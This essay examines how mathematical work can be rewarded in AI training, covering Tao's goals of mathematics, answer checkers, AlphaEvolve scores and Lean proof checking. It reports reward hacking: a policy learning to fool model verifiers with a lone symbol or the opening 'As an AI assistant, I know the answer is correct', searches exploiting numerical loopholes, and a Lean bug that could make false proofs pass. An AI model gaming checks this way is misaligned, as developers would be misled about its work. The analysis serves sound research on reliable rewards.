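Averaging the referees' scores would avoid the circle. A gets 5.7, and B and C tie at 6.0. But a referee can gain influence by using a wider range of marks. If the referee who favors clarity spreads her scores out, C wins, and if the one who favors technique does so, B wins. An editor could correct for this by putting all the scores on a common scale, but would have to decide how much one referee's strong preference should count against another's mild one.

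There might still be a correct set of weights. The example shows only that we can't work it out from the marks or by a vote. Someone has to choose the weights, and their choice depends on what they think mathematics is for.

### Five versions of one goal

Tao (2026) returned to this question in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe or like it, that AI tools will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and to consider what mathematicians would then want from research.

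Tao argues that progress on one goal of mathematics used to bring progress on the others. Someone solving a hard problem would develop a new technique, other researchers would take it up, students would learn it and someone would write a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore use one goal as a stand-in for the rest. Tao expects that if people use AI to optimize one or two goals, progress on those will no longer bring progress on the others. He examines problem solving in detail by writing down its goal five times.

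He starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. This doesn't require the solutions to be correct, and mathematicians with public email addresses regularly receive supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. His next version therefore requires someone to verify the solutions.

Verifying a proof doesn't show that anyone understands it. The online Erdős problems database already has dozens of submissions with AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are likely to be correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. He therefore adds that the mathematical community must also be able to understand the results.

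Clear exposition isn't enough either, and Tao thinks authors can overdo it. Human authors often leave signs that they found a step difficult, such as an apology, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. If an AI tool removes them, the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao includes his frustrated notes on a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and says that fighting through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. That paper would probably have scored poorly under a reward for readability.

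The fourth version requires other mathematicians to digest a result, accept it and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but Tao argues that they and their tools can't optimize acceptance on their own. He also drops the phrase "as many as possible" from this version.

Tao's last version adds that, over the long run, mathematicians should incorporate the result into the definitive theory of the field, in the form textbooks will teach, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to optimize. Even for this version, he puts a question mark after "final attempt".

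The later stages would be very inconvenient to use as rewards. A program can check a formal proof as soon as a model writes it, but nobody can tell then whether the proof will end up in a textbook.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that Tao's stages describe only what happens once a claim exists, not how someone came up with it. Tao himself says that theory building is at least as important as problem solving and needs its own analysis, so even the longest version of his stages covers only part of mathematics.

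He does suggest one fairly simple test. He thinks authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. In the spring he had told a symposium that the "correct metric" was whether someone could give a talk about a proof and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). This test would catch proofs that nobody understands, but it wouldn't rank the results that pass, and it tests the speaker as well as the proof.

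### Whether solving more problems can do harm

In a Caltech lecture on October 9, 2026, Tao went further, warning that "blind optimization" of problem solving, with no regard for other goals, has begun to damage the field's long-term prospects (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and a tool that reaches the solution too quickly may prevent them.

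An extra correct proof can make things worse, partly because mathematicians get credit for being first. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, an unofficial transcript of his Stanford talk, Tao imagines a program that verifies the classification of finite simple groups in a million lines of unreadable code. Mathematicians would still want a well-organized version that explained the key steps, but fewer people would volunteer to write it because they would no longer be first.

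Another reason is secrecy. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Tao says that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reports that Tao and 24 other Fields medalists signed a letter in September about AI's potential "destructive effect" on the field.

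Some evidence points the other way. On a panel in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described how a GPT model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. A week later, human mathematicians used its techniques to settle an unrelated problem. In that case a quick solution gave people new ideas, much as a good human proof would have.

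So the harm probably depends on whether people can learn from the proof and still have a reason to work on the subject. Thurston's experience with foliations, which didn't involve AI, fits this explanation. But nobody has yet measured whether the whole field is suffering, so that claim rests on arguments and individual cases.

### Journals, prizes and hiring committees

A practical objection is that mathematicians already rank mathematics when editors accept or reject papers, prize committees pick winners, and departments choose whom to hire. If they can do that, the argument goes, some working scale must exist, and a rough one may be all that training needs. Tao's 2007 essay partly supports this objection, since he warns that treating all contributions as equally important would deprive mathematics of direction and waste scarce money, time and journal pages.

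The objection shows that mathematicians can make many useful comparisons, but not that those comparisons fit on one scale. A hiring committee has to choose somebody by a deadline, even if its members have no settled view on how a brilliant expositor compares with a brilliant problem solver. Tao credits Gil Kalai with the observation that mathematicians can award separate prizes for exposition and creativity, and have different journals for different kinds of achievement. This lets them avoid some of the hardest comparisons.

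A more recent answer is that these rankings never measured quality directly. Baker, a mathematician who serves on several editorial boards, writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that committees have used a journal's prestige as a proxy for the quality of a paper, and the quality of someone's papers as a proxy for their mathematical ability. This was reasonable while only a well-trained person could prove an important theorem, but he thinks AI is now breaking the connection.

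Kontorovich calculated on the Quanta panel that an AI system given a thousand open problems would produce ten good papers a year at a success rate of 1 percent, which would be a fantastic career for a human. A committee that counted papers could no longer tell whether the person who submitted them understood any of the mathematics. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said on the same panel that mathematicians had always valued human understanding but had used "various proxies" for it, which they now have to examine. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a guest post on Tao's blog that likewise calls the mathematical result a proxy for understanding and says that the proxy "is now a problem".

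Journals are also under pressure. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey with 265 respondents, reports that the strain on reviewing was one of the concerns most shared by people with different opinions of AI. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model that works at the level of a Fields medalist becomes available for $100 a month.

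Baker's argument is stronger for judging mathematicians than for judging papers. He reports an emerging consensus among editors that journals should judge the mathematics, not how much AI contributed to it. This assumes that journals can still judge the mathematics. If they can, there is still a rough scale for papers, but hiring and tenure committees lose their evidence about the authors.

But the scale for papers partly relied on the same connection. When a human wrote a correct and original paper, at least one person usually understood it, could teach it to students and could say what to try next, so editors didn't need to score those things separately. A reward trained on their past decisions could therefore be high for a new AI-written paper that resembles the old ones, even if nobody can explain it.

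## The case for rewarding correct answers

Mathematicians who disagree about the merits of a proof will still agree on the answer to a competition problem. A final-answer reward relies on this agreement. The model gets 1 if its answer matches a stored one and 0 if it doesn't, and the rest of its solution doesn't affect the score.

Rewarding correct answers has large practical advantages. A program can compare two answers in a fraction of a second, so a developer can check millions of attempts. Anyone who runs the same program on the same answer gets the same result. A confident tone might sway a human judge, or a model that imitates one, but it won't make the program accept a wrong number.

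Supporters can also argue that right answers are evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will reach the right answer about 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will do so about 90 percent of the time. A blind guess on an AIME problem succeeds only once in a thousand tries, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. So a model that does well on many unfamiliar problems of this kind is probably reasoning well, and its designers can reward good reasoning without having to define it.

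### From a problem to a 1 or a 0

A typical check works like this:

1. The developers collect problems with known answers, usually from exams and competitions.
2. The model attempts a problem and puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, where a program can find it.
3. The program normalizes both answers by removing differences such as spaces, dollar signs and the comma in 1,000.
4. The program tests whether the two answers are equivalent. For example, it can subtract one from the other and see whether the result simplifies to zero.
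5. The model gets 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

Even the seemingly simple step of finding the answer in a model's output can go badly wrong. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a project on mathematics problems with images, one trained model's score on a test set seemed to collapse to 6.9 percent. The researchers checked the scoring by hand and concluded that the collapse was "entirely a parser bug". The model had been writing "Final answer: A." and the program didn't recognize it. This bug affected a test score, but in a reward it would have punished correct answers.

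Judging whether two answers are equivalent is harder. Suppose the stored answer is √2/2 and the model writes 1/√2. A program that compares the text will reject this, while one that can do algebra will subtract one from the other, get zero and accept it. Now suppose the stored answer is 90° and the model writes 0.5π. A program that drops the degree sign will compare 90 with 1.5708 and give the model 0. To accept the answer, it would have to treat 0.5π as an angle in radians. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this example along with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can write a rule for each such case, but can't foresee them all.

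The mistake affects what the model learns. Suppose four of eight attempts find the right angle, two in degrees and two in radians. With a perfect check, GRPO would give all four an advantage of +1. With the faulty check, the two answers in degrees get +1.73 and the two in radians get −0.58, the same as the four wrong answers. The update then discourages two correct solutions because of their notation.

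### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model could learn from this kind of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right, and the format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between two markers.

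The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that a policy can exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Nobody had rewarded the model for thinking longer or checking its work, but its responses grew longer and it began to reconsider earlier steps. (The base model had already read a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it didn't have to invent these habits from nothing.)

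The right-answer reward also didn't measure readability, another quality of good mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the team added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. The addition slightly reduced performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text.

Other developers soon adopted the method. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as a standard part of training language models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) notes that many projects since R1 have used rule-based checkers such as math-verify, an open-source program from Hugging Face. The method also works on a small scale. When Huang and colleagues trained a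 7-billion-parameter model with the same checker, its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41 to 55 percent. More recent work uses language models as checkers, mainly because rule-based checkers make too many mistakes.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured those mistakes on 8,000 examples from four training datasets. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the stored answer, after confirming that it agreed closely with human annotators. They tested three popular rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers on average, and 78 percent on the hardest dataset.

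A checker with the average figures would reject 140 of every 1,000 right answers, while fewer than 10 of every 1,000 answers it accepted would be wrong. A designer would probably prefer wrongly rejecting answers to wrongly accepting them, because the model then rarely gets credit for a wrong answer. But checkers were more likely to reject right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. They could therefore reject a larger share of right answers as models improve.

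One remedy is to have a small language model recheck answers that the rules reject. Using this check in training raised the average test score from 55.0 to 57.3 percent. But a language model can be fooled into accepting a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues gave several checking models wrong answers that contained tricks, such as a lone symbol or the opening "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". The table shows how often the tricks worked.

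| Checking model | Lone symbol, such as "{" | Misleading opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Huang and colleagues found that larger models did better, but neither size nor training a model to check answers reliably removed the problem. R1-Distill-Verifier, which they trained, was more accurate than the model they started from but easier to fool with a misleading opening. When they used it as a reward, the policy learned the lone-symbol trick on its own. xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, resisted nearly every attack.

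Aggarwal and colleagues studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers can be written in many ways. For example, the interval (2, ∞) and the inequality x > 2 describe the same numbers. They collected 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer was right, and had people decide. o3 was right in 94 percent of them. Because the sample included only disagreements, this isn't an overall error rate for either checker, but it suggests that math-verify's rules work poorly for this kind of answer.

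A 120-billion-parameter language model therefore checked the answers during training. Four smaller models trained this way improved by 7 to 18 percent on average on a benchmark of these problems. Comparing an answer with a stored one is much easier than judging a proof, so the model checker may be accurate enough. But it is also slower and more expensive, and it can be fooled. Avoiding these problems was part of the original case for checking answers.

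### Right answers from bad reasoning

Even a perfect answer check gives full credit to bad reasoning that happens to produce the right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions from a small model trained on outcome rewards and sorts those that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some contained an error that didn't affect the result. Others applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, as when someone looking for the largest solution of x² = 3x divides by x, which misses x = 0 but still gives the correct answer, 3. In others the numbers happened to work out, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. The strangest contained what the paper calls "Miracle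 Steps". In one example, the model wrote the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification. The paper investigates memorization as one possible explanation.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning seem to be common. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 26 percent of the correct responses in 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had flawed reasoning. Anthropic's Claude judged the reasoning, so the figure depends on its standards, and the researchers used the mathematics model as a starting point for training. Still, the finding weakens the argument about ten-step problems, which assumed that every mistake makes the answer wrong.

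A defender could reply that an unsound method fails on other problems, so training on enough of them should eliminate it. This is plausible for a trick like crossing out sixes, but less convincing for harmless errors and missing justifications, which can persist across many problems because they don't affect the reward.

Yu and colleagues investigated a related problem, that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it gets its answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles and other exercises outside mathematics, and measured its reasoning before and after.

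Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and see how likely it is to give the answer that it gave after the full reasoning. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and equals zero when they are the same. If the model is 90 percent sure of its answer from the start and stays that way, its CIR is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. If it gives the answer a probability of 10 percent until the last line and 90 percent at the end, its CIR is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms).

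The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On one matrix transformation task, the model got better at producing the right matrix while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on such tasks, so they tested this by training it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning. On the others, accuracy averaged 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning.

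Two remedies worked. The first, tested on eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, was to train the model on a stronger model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples per task, SR reached about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. The second was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the measurement after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

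These results come from small models, and many of the tasks may be easy to do without writing anything down. The model also used its reasoning more after training on some of the mathematical tasks, including geometry. The measures don't test whether each step is valid, so a solution with a miracle step could do well on both. Still, the results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning. This may not matter much to someone who only wants the answer, but someone who wants a proof needs the reasoning itself, and scoring its steps with a process reward requires some way to judge them besides checking the final answer.

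### Scores for constructions

Some problems don't need a stored answer, because a program can score any proposed solution directly. One example is finding the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions (where the spheres are circles), 12 in three, and unknown in 11.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, many of this kind. A language model proposes changes to computer programs that search for a solution, and an evaluator runs each program and scores what it finds. The better programs become the starting point for the next round. The scores select programs and don't retrain the language model, so this isn't reinforcement learning of the model, but whoever writes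 the score faces the same difficulties.

For the kissing number, the score is a penalty for overlaps. Every sphere has radius 1, and the outer spheres all touch the central one. If the centers of two outer spheres are a distance d apart and d is less than 2, the spheres overlap and add 2 − d to the penalty, so two centers 1.9 apart add 0.1. An arrangement with a total penalty of zero is valid. Because computers round numbers, the penalty may never reach exactly zero, but if it is tiny enough, mathematicians can prove that a valid arrangement exists close by. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, beating the previous record of 592.

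Unlike an answer key, such a score can reward a solution nobody has found before. It can also give credit for near misses, as in the search for counterexamples, but how much this helps depends on how the score is designed. In a problem about mutually touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on distances guided the search better than the obvious score, the number of cylinders touching.

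A score is only as reliable as the code that computes it. In one problem, the goal was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. Earlier work had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method to score above 0.411.

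For example, a program might estimate the area under a curve by measuring its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A curve with narrow spikes at those points and zero height elsewhere would seem to have a large area but have almost none. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, which can't contain such spikes. This restriction had worked well on similar problems.

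They mention other loopholes, such as code that has to confirm a function is positive everywhere but tests it only at selected points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes another project in which early AlphaEvolve runs exploited a loophole. The researchers wanted a way to rank singularities (points where a geometric shape isn't smooth) as a procedure simplified them. Some early solutions used a count of the objects the procedure had created so far, which the researchers had accidentally left in the data. This count reflects how long the procedure has been running, whether or not the singularity has become simpler.

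A separate, stricter check at the end can catch some of these errors. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) studies a number that measures how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. After the search, the researchers rounded their solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything without rounding errors, replacing each logarithm with a fraction on the safe side of its true value. The search could use fast, approximate arithmetic because the final claim didn't depend on that arithmetic.

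Numerical scores still cover a limited kind of mathematics. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. The best proven upper limit is 868, and lowering it means ruling out every arrangement larger than the new limit, which no single construction can do. People also may not learn much from a high-scoring solution. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve's best solution was a step function with 50,000 pieces, so irregular that the researchers had trouble plotting it. But some of AlphaEvolve's other constructions gave Tao ideas for two papers, so work guided by a numerical score can lead to understanding when a person follows it up. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) has since used problems with automatically checkable solutions to test whether AI systems can make discoveries.

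### Choosing problems to suit the reward

The need for an automatic check affects which problems developers choose. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions included Olympiad problems but no proofs. Guo and colleagues explain that they left proofs out because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. The DAPO team went further and converted every answer to a whole number.

Aggarwal and colleagues think the whole field has moved toward problems with simple answers because these are easy to score and help avoid inaccurate rewards. They examined seven widely used training datasets and found that most of the answers were short, and many were numbers or multiple-choice options.

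The answer format can also change which skill a problem tests. When the options were removed from a set of multiple-choice problems, o3's score fell from 69 to 63 percent and the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from 69 to 56 percent. Some drop was inevitable, since the models could no longer pick the right answer by luck. But in one example, Qwen had worked backward from the options, which a mathematician doing research wouldn't have. Without them, it made false assumptions and got the problem wrong.

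Their own benchmark requires more complicated answers, but it also leaves out proofs. Rewriting a proof as a question with a short answer usually removes the argument, which is the part that matters. Euclid contributed an argument that there are infinitely many primes, but if a model only has to say whether there are, the stored answer is "yes" and a random guess would be right half the time.

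## The case for rewarding machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant can score Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes, which an answer check can't do. The designer writes the theorem in a formal language, for example as "for every whole number n there is a prime p that is at least n", and the model writes a proof in the same language. A small program checks every step. The model gets a reward of 1 if the whole proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.

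Supporters argue that rewarding machine-checked proofs, like checking answers, doesn't require anyone to judge the work, but also covers problems that have no numerical answer. It also gives no credit for bad reasoning. A model that solves x² = 3x by dividing by x would have to prove that x isn't zero. Because it can't, its proof fails even if it ends with the right number.

Tao gives another reason in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. Weak human mathematicians usually write badly too, which warns the reader, but language models write convincingly whether they are right or wrong. He thinks forcing them to write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

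Even without AI, referees can struggle to check long proofs. Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* couldn't certify the whole proof, so he looked for a way to check it by computer. According to The Indian Express, the formal version took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

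### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In a programming language, every object has a type, such as "whole number" or "text". In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

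A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p first and a proof of q second. A proof of the theorem "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true" is therefore a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts. In Lean this is `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, where h is the pair and h.1 and h.2 are its first and second parts. Whatever p and q mean, the checker can work out that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so the new pair proves "q and p". If the writer forgot to swap the parts, the checker would reject the attempt because it has a proof of p where the theorem requires a proof of q.

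The part of Lean that does this is called the kernel. People and AI models rarely write long proofs in the raw form that the kernel checks. They use commands called tactics, such as one that starts a proof by induction, and Lean expands these into the raw proof. A tactic can contain bugs without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) emphasized that the trusted kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently.

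A user can also bypass Lean's kernel openly, by adding axioms, including false ones, or by skipping a proof with the keyword `sorry`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells readers to run a command that lists everything a theorem assumes. The list should contain at most three standard axioms, which cover equality between equivalent statements, equality between equivalent objects, and choosing an element from any nonempty collection.

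To turn this into a reward, the designer fixes the formal statement and has the model supply only the proof. After each attempt, a program checks that the statement hasn't changed, that the code compiles and that the proof uses no extra axioms. The reward is 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise, and GRPO or another algorithm can use it like any other outcome reward.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton use as their mathematical example, learned from this kind of reward. People have written too few formal problems to train such a system, so the DeepMind team had a language model translate problems written in ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalization. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement.

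The program searches for a proof much as AlphaZero searches for a good move. At each step, Lean lists the remaining goals. The program chooses a tactic, and Lean applies it and returns the new goals or an error. Suppose the goal is to show that n(n + 1) is even. One tactic splits it into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n, and further tactics prove each one. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. The program learns from the proofs it finds and gets better at choosing tactics, so later searches can prove harder theorems. Chen and Jiang describe the general division of labor as one in which the AI explores and Lean confirms.

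DeepMind performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students where most problems ask for proofs. *Nature* published the paper on this work in November 2025, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

The reward is still all or nothing, so a proof with a thousand valid steps and one gap gets 0. One remedy is to divide a theorem into smaller ones and check each separately.

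### Provers in 2026

By 2026, general-purpose models could write long formal proofs. De Moura's talk described a model that had no special training in theorem proving but translated a compression program into Lean and proved that the translated code was correct.

A much larger example came in September, when Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in his 1993 version. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems on the way and used 29,500 of them.

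The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which. Agents could then pick a theorem, prove it and have Lean check it long before the full proof was ready. The run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, has a five-year grant of £1 million.

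Companies are also formalizing whole reference works. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the startup Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, about 7,654 pages of algebra, geometry and number theory, into some 16 million lines of Lean.

In these projects, Lean checked the work of already-trained models. But a training reward would depend on the same check, so anything it missed here could also cause problems in training.

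### Faults in the checker

Proof assistants, like other software, have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a one-page "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's logical definition of one operation did not match the compiled code for it. The mismatch produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The fault lay outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The trick was also visible in the proof's list of axioms, which included an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

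Such a fault would matter more in training than in a library of theorems. If one of eight attempts at an otherwise impossible theorem found the trick, GRPO would give that attempt an advantage of +2.65, and the same trick would work on every other theorem. Tao told Live Science that AI models given a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". A reward program that ignored the list of axioms could train a model to exploit the compiler instead of proving theorems.

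Buzzard looked for this kind of cheating in the Fermat proof. He had an agent find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned himself and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the rest of the code clearly developed the mathematics the proof needs.

Defenders of formal checking can also use several kernels written by different people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The most demanding test so far began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution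 of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no version for human readers.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started checking it the same day. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. His version of Lean still contained the fault Trail of Bits found, but the trick that exploits it would have added a fourth axiom to the list. Two independently written kernels, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the full proof. One took 28 minutes and the other just over three minutes, on powerful computers.

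The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean community and that of Mathlib, its main community library of formal mathematics, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The checks used an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. For anyone who trusts set theory, as most mathematicians do, this answers the worry that Lean's own logic might be flawed.

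These precautions make a false positive in the kernel very unlikely, but a valid proof can still fail for practical reasons. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, couldn't process the Riemann proof because they didn't support one construction in it. Another checker stopped on five files when it reached its default step limit, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. He could look into each case, but a reward program that treats every timeout as a failure would give those proofs 0 and train the model to avoid similar ones.

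### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement is the one somebody had in mind. The two can differ even in simple arithmetic. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines the result as 0 when the usual answer would be negative, as in 3 − 5 = 0.

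Suppose someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by writing that no positive natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

$$c^3 - a^3 - b^3 = 0$$

On paper, this rearranges a³ + b³ = c³. Suppose all three numbers are 1. Lean works from left to right, so 1 − 1 gives 0, and 0 − 1 gives 0 again. The equation holds, so a prover can refute the supposed theorem in one line. The kernel correctly accepts the refutation, because the statement as written is false. Declaring the numbers to be integers fixes the mistake, since 1 − 1 − 1 is then −1. Writing the equation with addition also works.

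Translation mistakes that make a problem easy will be overrepresented among a prover's successes. If an AI model translates 1,000 open problems and makes 50 of them easy by mistake, a prover might solve all 50, along with a tenth of the 950 correct translations. Then 50 of its 145 successes, or 34 percent, would be proofs of the wrong statement, even though only 5 percent of the translations were wrong.

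This matters less for training than for a list of solved problems. A valid proof of the wrong statement still consists of valid steps, so a model can learn something from it. A model trained with GRPO also stops learning from a statement once every attempt at it succeeds. But a company that announced 145 solved problems would be wrong about 50 of them.

For a single famous theorem, human review removes most of this risk. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line in Mathlib: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies an arbitrary one and the statement excludes s = 1.) A number theorist can check this statement in minutes, though checking the definition of the zeta function takes longer.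 *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described such a statement for Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof.

The reviewers also had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was this statement and didn't only have the same name. Lean lets a user redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. The reviewers therefore put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the 17 million lines. Anthropic ran a similar comparison for Fermat.

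The final result of a machine-checked proof can be trusted without anyone reviewing the thousands of smaller theorems inside it. In the Fermat run, according to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote and checked the rest. A badly named or oddly defined lemma does no harm if the kernel confirms that the final theorem follows.

The Stacks Project is harder because people want to use all of it, so every definition and theorem in its 7,654 pages has to keep its intended meaning. The same goes for a training set of millions of autoformalized problems, if its designers care which problems the model learns to solve. People can't review all of these statements, so designers have to check samples or rely on another AI model's judgment.

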